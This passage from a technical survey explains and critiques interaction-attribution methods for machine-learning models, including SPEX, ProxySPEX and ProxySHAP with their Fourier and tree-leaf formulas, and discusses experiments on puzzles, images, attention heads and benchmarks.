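The follow-up doesn't confirm every detail of the interaction. If the four words acted purely as an AND, changing "trolley" would have been enough to remove the effect. Either the model treats "tram" almost like "trolley", or "pulling" and "lever" can mislead it without the word "trolley". Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would help show which explanation is right, as would replacing four unrelated words for comparison, but Butler and colleagues report neither test.

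The explanation also doesn't carry over to another model. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs, and SPEX attributed its errors largely to the last sentence, about the muscle strain, with a strong interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". For a person, that sentence is one more reason not to pull the lever, but deleting it raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%. SPEX had identified a real but minor cause of error, since the model still failed in about four runs out of five.

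Neither case can show that a model memorised the original puzzle, because masking reveals which words matter, not how the model came to depend on them. Studies of many puzzles provide better evidence of memorisation. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. With extended reasoning switched off, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but 50.7% of the altered versions. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, saw eleven leading models confidently give the original solutions to altered puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), all the models did better when the altered puzzles were set in an unfamiliar context, much as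 GPT-4o mini did with synonyms.

These studies show that the problem persisted in models after GPT-4o mini, but none of them used SPEX to find the words responsible. The language models in the SPEX experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 benchmark by Thies and colleagues covers 54 datasets and some newer models, but it doesn't evaluate SPEX.

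## ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masked outputs

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model calls for a long input, which is usually impractical when each call means training a new model. ProxySPEX (Butler et al., NeurIPS 2025) needs fewer. It masks the input at random, fits decision trees that predict the model's output from the mask, and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients instead of the model's.

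### Large groups and their subsets

Besides sparsity and low degree, ProxySPEX relies on a third property, hierarchy. If a group of three words has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it usually have large ones too. To measure this, Butler and colleagues define the direct subset rate. Let L be the list of groups with the k largest coefficients. A direct subset of a group is what remains after removing one feature, and the rate is the average share of direct subsets that are also on the list:

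DSR = (1/k) Σ_{S∈L} (1/|S|) · (number of features i in S for which S without i is in L).

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group counts as 1 by convention. The groups {1} and {2} each have one direct subset, the empty group, which is on the list, so they also count as 1. The group {1, 3} has two direct subsets, {1} and {3}, but only {1} is on the list, so it counts as 1/2. The rate is the average, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

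Butler and colleagues took 20 film reviews and 20 captioned pictures, and for each one ran SPEX with enough masks to reach an R² above 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. They also computed the staircase rate, which is the share of groups that we can build up one feature at a time without leaving the list. It was nearly 100%. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of groups whose subsets are all on the list, and it fell somewhat as the lists grew. In the example with four groups, the staircase rate is 1 and the strong hierarchy rate is 3/4.

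Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier basis rather than from the models. An AND of d features is a single product, but it has 2^d equally large Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of the features. With k = 2^d, the direct subset rate is 1. We therefore can't tell from a high rate whether a model builds large interactions out of smaller ones or computes ANDs.

Single features also inflate the rate, because each one counts fully if the empty group is on the list. A list with the empty group, 60 single words and 39 pairs has a rate of 80.5% even if, on average, only half of the words in each pair are also listed on their own. SPEX also decodes small groups more easily than large ones, so it may have missed some large groups that have no subsets on the list.

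### Why trees can use the hierarchy

The algorithm only needs the Fourier coefficients to be hierarchical, whatever the reason. A decision tree applies a series of tests of the form "does the mask keep feature i?", and each path ends in a number. The usual learning method greedily picks the test that reduces the squared error most, then does the same within each branch.

With uniform masks, we can express these reductions in Fourier coefficients. If the first question is about feature i, the average output is F(∅) + F({i}) in the branch where i is masked and F(∅) − F({i}) in the branch where it is kept. The squared error therefore falls by F({i})². If both branches then ask about j, it falls by a further

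F({j})² + F({i, j})².

The pair's coefficient doesn't affect how much the first split reduces the error, but it counts in full for the second. In the invented review "Never fails. Superb.", a first split on "never" reduces the error by 0.56, while a first split on "fails" would reduce it by only 0.06, the least of any word. After the split on "never", a split on "fails" reduces the error by 1.63, nearly all of which comes from the pair's coefficient of 1.25.

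If v were just the parity of "never" and "fails", splitting on either word first would not reduce the error, so a greedy tree would not favor either one. A greedy tree can find a group if it can add the group's features one at a time, which makes the staircase rate the most relevant of the three measures. Butler and colleagues cite a proof by Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian that decision trees learn staircase functions, such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.

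### From masks to a short list of coefficients

ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly and calls the model on each. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs one at a time, training each tree to predict the error left by the earlier ones and adding a small fraction of its prediction to the total. Butler and colleagues choose the trees' depth, their number (500 to 5,000) and that fraction by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the trees on four fifths of the masks and tests them on the rest.

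The next step reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees exactly, with an algorithm that Butler and colleagues took from Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*. It starts at the ends of the paths and works upwards. A path's final number is a constant, so its only coefficient is that of the empty group. At a split on feature i, let F_0 be the coefficients of the branch where i is masked and F_1 those of the branch where it is kept. Each group S in either branch then gives two coefficients:

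F(S) = (F_0(S) + F_1(S))/2 and F(S ∪ {i}) = (F_0(S) − F_1(S))/2.

The formulas hold because (1 + χ_i)/2 is 1 when i is masked and 0 when it is kept, and (1 − χ_i)/2 is the reverse.

Consider a tree that gives 8 when features 1 and 2 are both kept and 0 otherwise. It first asks about feature 1. If the mask drops it, the answer is 0. If the mask keeps it, the tree asks about feature 2, and the answer is 0 or 8. The lower split has the coefficients (0 + 8)/2 = 4 for the empty group and (0 − 8)/2 = −4 for {2}. At the upper split, the other branch is 0 throughout, so the coefficients are:

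| Group | Calculation | F |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0 + 4)/2 | 2 |
| {1} | (0 − 4)/2 | −2 |
| {2} | (0 − 4)/2 | −2 |
| {1, 2} | (0 + 4)/2 | 2 |

At order two, the Faith-Banzhaf score of the pair is (−2)² × 2 = 8, and the scores of the two individual features and the intercept are zero, which reproduces the tree's output exactly. At order one, each feature scores 4 and the intercept is −2.

The conversion table in the *ProxySPEX* paper misprints the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T), which would make the pair's index −4. The factor should be (−2)^|T|, which gives 8. The table's formula for Faith-Banzhaf is correct.

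For a sequence of trees, the algorithm adds up the coefficients of all the trees. A tree of depth d contains no group with more than d features, so depth limits the size of the interactions ProxySPEX can find. Gorji and colleagues bound the number of coefficients per tree by a multiple of 4^d. Counting them directly gives at most 22 for three levels of splits and 342 for five. Five thousand trees with five levels could therefore have up to 1.7 million coefficients, though many would belong to the same groups.

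ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. On reviews and captioned pictures, about 200 were enough to match the R² of the full set. Thies and colleagues describe a rule that keeps the smallest set with at least 95% of the sum of all squared coefficients. Taken literally, this sum includes the coefficient of the empty group, which is the average output. If v averages 10 with a variance of 1, that coefficient alone makes up 99% of the sum, and the rule would discard all the others. Subtracting the average output first prevents this. But any rule based on squared coefficients preserves R² better than it preserves the scores of larger groups. For example, when the variance is 1, a triple with a coefficient of 0.02 hardly affects R², but its order-three score is −0.16.

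An optional last step refits the coefficients by regressing the model's outputs on the parities of the remaining groups. This is the same regression on random masks as before, but with about 200 columns instead of one for every possible group. ProxySPEX uses the refitted values only if they lower the cross-validation error.

Converting the list to Faith-Banzhaf scores takes no further model calls, as with SPEX. The software package shapiq can compute Faith-Banzhaf with ProxySPEX, but users have to select it because the default is a version of the Shapley interaction index.

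### Fewer calls than SPEX

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX in the same comparison where SPEX had trouble matching LASSO. They used α·n·log₂ n masks, with α between 2 and 8, taking this scaling from sparse regression theory as a rule of thumb. The ranges in the table run from the shortest inputs to the longest.

| Data | Inputs | Features | Masks, α = 2 | Masks, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
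| Sentiment | 20 | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 patches and words | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

The model for MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, was CLIP. The paper's main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but its appendix lists the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both. It is therefore unclear whether the results on these two datasets hold for 8-billion-parameter models.

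On the reviews and the captioned pictures, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Its R² was roughly 15–25% higher on average than that of LASSO on single features, and the gap widened as α grew, because LASSO stopped improving.

The speedup was smaller, about 3 times with DistilBERT and 5 times with CLIP. For the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster because its decoding takes little computation, while ProxySPEX has to fit many sets of trees. Butler and colleagues list three depths, three numbers of trees and two learning rates, and trying all 18 combinations with five-fold cross-validation takes 90 fits. This fitting time matters less when the model itself is slow to run.

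The comparison with LASSO shows that interactions help, but not that trees are the best way to find them. Butler and colleagues excluded methods that list every interaction as infeasible for so many features. This is true for groups of five words in a long review, but a captioned picture with 85 features has only 3,656 coefficients up to order two. LASSO with pairwise terms would have been feasible there, and a much stronger baseline.

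The ProxySPEX paper also uses the explanations to choose which features to remove. If each feature has a single score, sorting the scores is enough. With interactions, the effect of removing a feature depends on which others are removed, so the paper finds the best set by solving an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Each product in the polynomial becomes a 0/1 variable, with constraints that tie it to its features. For a pair, the constraints are y_12 ≤ y_1, y_12 ≤ y_2 and y_1 + y_2 < 2 + y_12, which make y_12 equal 1 exactly when the mask keeps both features. With α = 8, removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO.

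### Where the trees fail

To test the role of hierarchy, Butler and colleagues built two artificial functions, each using ten random groups of five features. The first has random Fourier coefficients on all ten groups and all their subsets. On this function and on the real reviews, boosted trees predicted v better than LASSO, neural networks or random forests, which average separately grown trees instead of adding up corrections as boosting does.

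The second function has coefficients only on the ten groups themselves, and the boosted trees did poorly on it. Every single-feature coefficient is zero, so by the formula for the first split, no first question reduces the error. The same is true of the second, third and fourth questions. The fifth member of a group becomes useful only when a path already includes the other four, and a greedy learner can reach that point only by luck. SPEX should do well on this function, because it decodes each group without needing its subsets, and ten coefficients would rarely collide in 256 bins.

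As with SPEX, a low R² on new masks would reveal this failure, but R² would not show whether the list of groups changes from one set of masks to another. Sanchez and Yu treat stability under small changes as a basic requirement for explanations, and cite an older tree-based method, the iterative random forest, as a good example. That method refits its trees on many random resamples of the data and keeps only the interactions that recur. ProxySPEX could do the same without any new model calls.

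Other researchers have also found boosted trees to be good proxies. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which scores the contributors to a text-to-image model, compared four kinds of proxy on five measures of the generated images. Boosted trees had the lowest cross-validation error on four of them. On the fifth, the error was 95 for a small neural network, 140 for boosted trees and 595 for a linear model.

### Fifty thousand training images

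In the largest application, the features are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as frogs, horses and trucks. Each mask selects the images used to train a classifier, and v is the trained classifier's margin on one test image, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

Butler and colleagues used the published margins of 300,000 classifiers that Ilyas and other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images. Every classifier can be run on every test picture, so the same 300,000 masks work for all the pictures. Butler and colleagues explained the classifiers' outputs on 60 test pictures, six from each class. With 50,000 features, 300,000 masks correspond to an α of only 0.38, far below the range in the other tests.

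Butler and colleagues looked for redundant images, whose combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and synergistic images, whose combined effect is larger than that sum. For example, if either of two near-identical frogs alone raises the margin by 1 and both together also raise it by 1, their interaction is −1. For a picture of a car, they show a synergy between a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe, and they suggest that each shares a visual trait with the test picture. For a horse, they found a redundant cluster of dogs with similar outlines.

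The scores behind these examples are Möbius coefficients, which are a questionable choice here. A pair's coefficient is computed with everything else masked, so it describes classifiers trained on at most those two images, whereas each of the 300,000 classifiers was trained on about 25,000. The coefficient also includes the Fourier coefficients of every larger group that contains the pair. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the top "synergistic" pair for a picture of a frog consists of redundant bird images, because the birds also belong to strong higher-order interactions. The order-two Faith-Banzhaf score, 4F(S), would leave out the larger groups and describe the pair's average effect in classifiers like those Ilyas and colleagues trained.

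Some pairs could also appear to interact by chance, because 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs. If we estimated each pair's Fourier coefficient by averaging over 300,000 masks, the typical error would be 0.0018 standard deviations of v, but the largest error among all the pairs would be about 0.012. A pair would have to explain more than 0.014% of the variance to stand out. Butler and colleagues don't report R² for these fits. They also didn't retrain a classifier without the images they found, which would be the most direct check.

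### Attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Butler and colleagues ran separate experiments on the first three layers, the middle three (14–16) and the last three, so each experiment had 96 heads as features. For v they used the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history from the MMLU benchmark. They evaluated v on 5,000 random masks per experiment. Each mask took 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor, so the 5,000 took about two and a half hours.

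They then searched for the best heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and measured the pruned models' accuracy on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than LASSO's at every level and in all three groups of layers. Its choices also beat the simpler method of trying 5,000 random masks of the required size and keeping the best. In some cases the pruned model was more accurate than the full one. With 111 questions, though, an accuracy near 75% has a sampling error of about four percentage points, and all the questions came from one subject.

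The coefficients also suggest that the heads' effects mostly add up in the first layers, while in the last ones interactions account for more of the variance, chiefly between heads of the same layer. Some of the interaction within layers may come from the way Butler and colleagues masked the heads. After setting some outputs to zero, they scaled up the remaining ones to compensate, so if a layer keeps 16 of its 32 heads, they double the output of each. Removing one head therefore changes the contributions of all the remaining heads in its layer, which can create interactions between heads that would otherwise be independent. The scaling was the same in all layers, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions grow with depth.

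For some purposes the interactions are unnecessary. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five heads of the same model that matter most for arithmetic word problems. They used LASSO on single heads and treated interactions as noise. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on those problems when they switched off the five heads that each method picked:

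| Method | Heads searched | Model evaluations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 |
| LASSO, single heads | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 |
| LASSO, single heads | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 |

LASSO did about as well with fewer evaluations, even though it searched the whole model. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues used, but it searched only layers 14 to 16, which include the two heads that Bair and colleagues found to cause most of the loss.

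The result doesn't conflict with the pruning experiment, because the tasks differ. Switching off five of 1,024 heads leaves the model close to its normal state, where the heads' separate effects may add up well enough, and two heads dominate anyway. Pruning removes a large share of a layer's heads at once, so whether a head is dispensable depends on which others remain. A list with one score per head can't represent that dependence.

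## ProxySHAP: exact scores from trees, and correcting what the trees miss

ProxySPEX reports the scores of its trees, so wherever the trees differ from the model, the explanation is wrong. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits trees to masked outputs. It then computes the trees' scores without discarding any coefficients and can estimate a correction for the trees' errors.

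The correction relies on linearity. If h is the proxy, then v = h + (v − h), and so

E_S(v) = E_S(h) + E_S(v − h).

The first term is the proxy's score, which we can compute exactly. The second is the score of the residual, the part of v that the proxy misses.

Take the invented review "Never fails. Superb." and suppose the proxy is a single tree that asks about "never" and "fails" but not about "superb":

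| Words kept | v | Proxy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| never | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| fails | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| superb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never, fails | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| never, superb | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| fails, superb | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| never, fails, superb | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The tree's order-two scores are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", 5 for the pair "never fails", and zero for "superb" and both pairs that contain it. The residual's scores are −0.5 for "never", −0.5 for "fails", 0.5 for "superb", zero for "never fails" and 1 for each of the other two pairs. Adding the two sets of scores gives the true scores.

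With a long input, we know the residual on only a sample of masks, so the correction is noisy. Suppose we have only the four masks from the earlier sampling example, which keep no words, only "never", only "fails", and the full review. Averaging the residuals with the right signs gives a correction of 1 for "never" with "superb", which happens to be exact. But it also gives a correction of 2 for "never fails", which raises that score from the correct value of 5 to 7.

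### What one leaf contributes

A mask reaches a leaf, the end of a path, if it keeps every feature in one set, R, and none of the features in another, L. If the leaf's value is c, its contribution to the tree's output is

c Π_{i∈R} x_i Π_{j∈L} (1 − x_j) = c Σ_{T⊆L} (−1)^|T| Π_{i∈R∪T} x_i.

The right-hand side is a sum of products, so its coefficients are the leaf's Möbius coefficients. They are c(−1)^|T| for each group R ∪ T and zero for all other groups. Any index with a formula in Möbius coefficients therefore has a formula for leaves too.

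The simplest case is the Banzhaf interaction index. For a group S whose features all lie on the path, with u of them in L, it is

c (−1)^u / 2^(|L|+|R|−|S|).

The path sets |L| + |R| − |S| conditions on features outside S, and a random mask satisfies each with probability 1/2. The sign of the joint effect flips once for each feature in S that must be masked out to reach the leaf. If S contains a feature that is not on the path, the joint effect of S at this leaf is zero.

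For Faith-Banzhaf, Thies and colleagues put the leaf's coefficients into the formula from Tsai and colleagues and collect equal terms. With r = |R|, q = |L|, s = |S| and maximum order ℓ, the leaf adds cλ to the score of S, where

λ = (−1)^u [R ⊆ S] + Σ_i (−1)^(u+i+ℓ−s) (1/2)^(r+u+i−s) C(q−u, i) C(r+u+i−s−1, ℓ−s).

The bracket is 1 if S contains all of R and 0 otherwise. The sum runs from the larger of 0 and ℓ − r − u + 1 up to q − u. The first term is the group's own Möbius coefficient, and the sum is the group's share of the products that are too large for the explanation.

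We can check this on the tree from the previous section, whose only nonzero leaf has value 8, R = {1, 2} and an empty L. At ℓ = 2 the sum has no terms. The bracket is 1 for the pair and 0 for a single feature, so the pair scores 8 and each single feature scores 0. At ℓ = 1 the bracket is still 0 for each feature, but the sum has one term, i = 0, which equals 1/2, so each feature scores 4. The same calculation for the empty group gives −1/4, so the intercept is −2. These scores match the ones we found from the Fourier coefficients.

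If the mask must instead keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, the leaf equals 8x_1 − 8x_1x_2. At ℓ = 2, feature 1 scores 8 and the pair scores −8. At ℓ = 1, feature 1 scores 4 and feature 2 scores −4.

### The cost compared with Fourier extraction

Scoring one group takes a single pass over the leaves, so the time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. A group can have a nonzero score only if its features occur together on some path, which rules out most groups when the input is long. The Fourier method that ProxySPEX uses can produce (4^d + 2)/3 coefficients from a tree with d levels of splits, or 21,846 for eight levels.

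Thies and colleagues timed both methods on nine datasets. Reading scores from the leaves was 2 to more than 10,000 times faster, depending on the dataset and the depth, except for groups of three in trees of depth three, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster.

For Faith-Banzhaf, though, the exponential growth is avoidable. The index uses only the Fourier coefficients of groups with at most ℓ features. The recursion can compute these without the coefficients of larger groups, so it could drop the larger groups at every split. At order two, a tree with eight levels would then have at most 1,794 coefficients. The timings compare ProxySHAP with the full extraction, so they overstate ProxySHAP's advantage for this index.

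ProxySPEX also loses accuracy by keeping only its largest coefficients. When Thies and colleagues raised the share of the sum of squared coefficients that it keeps, its scores moved towards ProxySHAP's. On one dataset with 85 features, a threshold of 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients, and the scores hardly improved.

### Correcting with the same masks or with new ones

The idea of correcting a proxy came from RegressionMSR, the method in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. RegressionMSR scores only single features. With trees as the proxy, its error was up to 3.4 times lower than the best earlier estimator's for Shapley values, and up to 390 times lower for other weightings of the masks. But with few model calls, the trees fitted poorly and an ordinary linear regression did better.

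RegressionMSR is consistent, meaning that it returns the exact values once all 2^n masks have been sampled. But it can be biased, meaning wrong on average over random samples, if we fit the trees and measure the residuals on the same masks. Fitting makes the residuals on those masks too small, so the correction is also too small and the estimate stays too close to the proxy's score.

Cross-fitting removes this bias. We split the masks into several parts. For each part, we fit a proxy on all the other parts and measure its residuals on the held-out part. We then average the results across parts. This lets us use every mask for both fitting and correcting, though never both for the same proxy.

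ProxySHAP instead fits the trees and corrects their errors on the same masks, because Thies and colleagues found that using separate masks was less accurate. But they tested only a single split, which leaves fewer masks for both the trees and the correction. Cross-fitting wastes much less data, so it might still help.

### Why the correction gets noisier for larger groups

To estimate the residual's scores, ProxySHAP uses the sample-reuse method that Fumagalli and colleagues extended to interactions. The method multiplies each residual by its weight in the index and divides the result by the probability of drawing its mask. The noise is large when a mask has a high weight but is rarely drawn.

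This happens with the Shapley interaction index if we draw masks so that every size is equally likely. For a pair among 60 features, the index gives a weight of 1/59 to the mask that drops exactly that pair. But 1,770 masks drop two features, so the probability of drawing this one is 1/(61 × 1,770). When we draw it, the estimate multiplies its residual by 1,830. For a group of three, the factor is about 36,000.

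Thies and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting variance. Let M be the largest absolute value of the function we are averaging, m the number of masks and s the size of the group. For the Shapley interaction index, the variance is at most of the order of

M² log n / m for s = 1, and M² n^(s−1) / m for s ≥ 2.

They also show that some functions reach this order, so no better general bound is possible. Their appendix separately shows that, with the same way of drawing masks, the variance for the Banzhaf interaction index is at most of the order of M² 4^s √n / m. Drawing every mask with equal probability removes the factor of √n.

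Their exact formulas give these worst-case factors for 60 features, each to be multiplied by M²/m:

| Group size | Shapley, sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, masks equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 16 |
| 3 | 2,285 | 284 | 64 |

Fair coin tosses are better for estimating Banzhaf scores, since they cut the variance by a factor of 4.4 (last column). The experiments drew sizes with equal probability unless stated otherwise. The bounds also assume that the function is fixed before we draw the masks, but the residual depends on the masks when the trees are fitted to them.

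Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, they recommend it only if the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1), where k is the largest group size. This second condition is a rough guide. For pairs among 60 features, n^(k−1) is 60, so a thousand calls would easily meet the condition, but in their experiments the correction helped at medium lengths only with more than 10,000 calls.

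The correction was less useful for Banzhaf scores than for Shapley scores. With 35,000 masks, it improved Shapley pair scores for inputs of up to 90 features, but stopped improving Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 features. Noise alone can't explain this, because Banzhaf pairs have the smaller factor in the table. A more likely reason is that the trees already estimate Banzhaf scores well. Banzhaf scores depend much less than Shapley scores on nearly full and nearly empty masks, and a fitted tree has few examples of those to learn from.

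### Single-word scores and the software

The correction as Thies and colleagues state it doesn't cover every Faith-Banzhaf score, because it needs a weight that depends only on the size of the group, the number of other features present and n. Faith-Banzhaf scores have such a weight for groups of the largest allowed size, where they equal the Banzhaf interaction index. The scores of smaller groups also depend on ℓ, and the paper gives no sampling formula for them. This affects only the second term, since the paper's leaf formula covers all Faith-Banzhaf scores.

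A simple way to correct what the trees miss is to draw masks uniformly, estimate the residual's Fourier coefficients for all groups of up to ℓ features by averaging, and convert them to scores in the usual way. However, the resulting scores are noisy for single words. In a 60-word text at order two, a single word's score can have a typical error nearly four times that of a pair's score.

The software package shapiq already goes further than the paper. Its version of ProxySHAP passes the residuals and the user's chosen index to the sample-reuse estimator, and the documentation lists Faith-Banzhaf as an option for that estimator. The correction is on by default for inputs of any length, so anyone explaining a long text should consider switching it off.

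The code also sets the intercept to the output on the empty mask. This is right for indices that must match the model's output on that mask, but the Faith-Banzhaf intercept is usually different. For the three-word review at order one, it should be −1.5 instead of 0. Using 0 would lower R² from 0.40 to −0.36, even if all the other scores were exact. A user who wants to predict outputs from the scores should reset the intercept so that the average prediction over random masks equals the average output.

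### Fifty-four datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and three sampling methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, film reviews and molecules, with 12 to 1,776 features. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset and measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores. They also tried a linear proxy, a regression on products of features like the one we used for short reviews.

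| Target | Usually the most accurate | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, pairs | ProxySHAP with trees | KernelSHAP-IQ on some datasets with about 30 features and many calls |
| Shapley, groups of three | ProxySHAP with trees | the linear proxy on a few datasets |
| Banzhaf, pairs | ProxySHAP with trees | the linear proxy on some datasets, with 35 and 101 features among them |
| Banzhaf, groups of three | ProxySHAP with trees | few |

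ProxySHAP's error was often several orders of magnitude lower. According to the abstract, it had the lowest error at both small and large budgets, but the appendix reports exceptions for KernelSHAP-IQ.

The Banzhaf targets were Banzhaf interaction indices, so the results apply to the largest groups in a Faith-Banzhaf explanation, but not to single-word scores in an explanation of order two or three.

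The comparison also put ProxySPEX at some disadvantage. Thies and colleagues used one default setting to give every method the same trees, whereas ProxySPEX normally chooses its settings by cross-validation. Cross-validation made ProxySHAP much more accurate, and it often selected about 2,000 shallow trees instead of the default 100 trees of depth six. On the three datasets with more than a thousand features, they tried a fixed setting of 2,000 trees of depth three, which improved ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX. Fourier extraction takes little computation with trees that shallow, so on the longest inputs ProxySHAP's advantage must come mainly from keeping all the coefficients.

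### Explaining trees with trees

A more serious concern is that the explained models were themselves boosted trees for 24 of the 54 datasets, including every dataset with more than 35 features. To mask a feature of these models, Thies and colleagues replaced its value with one from another row of the data, and averaged the model's output over 50 such rows. For any one row, each test in the model's trees either has a fixed result or depends only on whether the mask keeps the feature being tested. So v is itself a sum of decision trees over masks, which is the kind of function the proxy can represent.

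This choice was practical. Nobody can run a model on all masks of 100 features, but for a tree model the leaf formula gives the true scores. Thies and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but say that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on models that are not trees, including TabPFN (a neural network for tables), image and language transformers, graph networks and artificial sums of ANDs.

This answers the objection for short inputs, but there is much less evidence for long ones. The largest real dataset with exact scores and a model other than trees has 35 features. The artificial functions have 70 and 90 features but consist of only 30 and 10 products, respectively. The only text dataset consists of 14-word reviews classified by DistilBERT, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long prompts to a large language model.

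### Pictures and captions again

The most direct test of Faith-Banzhaf used CLIP, which is not a tree model. Thies and colleagues estimated second-order scores for 200 captioned photographs, each with about 60 to 72 features, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. No exact scores exist for inputs of this size, so the researchers added and removed features in the order each explanation ranked them, and measured how far apart the resulting similarities were.

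Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than both ProxySPEX and FIxLIP's regression, and it took about as long as the regression. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result, as expected from the 30-feature rule.

The regression in this comparison got one value of v from each call. FIxLIP's shortcut is to encode pictures and captions separately, which yields about 26,000 values from 1,000 calls for the larger CLIP model and about 279,000 for the smaller one. In a further test with this shortcut, ProxySHAP was still useful when few calls were available, mostly for the larger model. Its lead is therefore clearest for models that process the whole input together, since they can't use the shortcut.

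A second test on 30 photographs measured R² with 100 to 10,000 calls, and ProxySHAP again did best at small budgets. But the printed formula for R² divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs, not by their variance. If the similarities averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 2, predicting 20 for every mask would score 0.99. So these values are not comparable with the R² in earlier sections unless the outputs were centred first.

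### Estimators since May 2026

Later work has focused on choosing better masks. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses the results so far to pick each new mask. It models v with a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and picks the mask expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The method needs few model calls but a lot of computation between them.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts that computation by a factor of up to 1,634. The method calls the model on each mask and its complement and keeps only half the difference between the two outputs, which is all that Shapley values depend on. It is more accurate on average than RegressionMSR and other estimators with fixed sampling schemes in the same total time, when a call takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls are enough.

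This would work for Banzhaf values, but not for the order-two scores of pairs. A pair has the same parity on a mask and its complement, so subtracting the two outputs cancels the part of v we want to measure.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) replaces the trees with a tensor network, a product of small arrays linked like the atoms of a molecule. On small molecules, as few as 50 model calls gave Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. The method computes the scores from the fitted network without a residual correction, so any error in the network remains in the scores. The paper computes only Shapley values and interactions, but the network defines a polynomial whose variables can take any value between 0 and 1. The polynomial's mixed derivative for two features, with every variable at 1/2, is their Banzhaf interaction index, and hence their order-two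 Faith-Banzhaf score.
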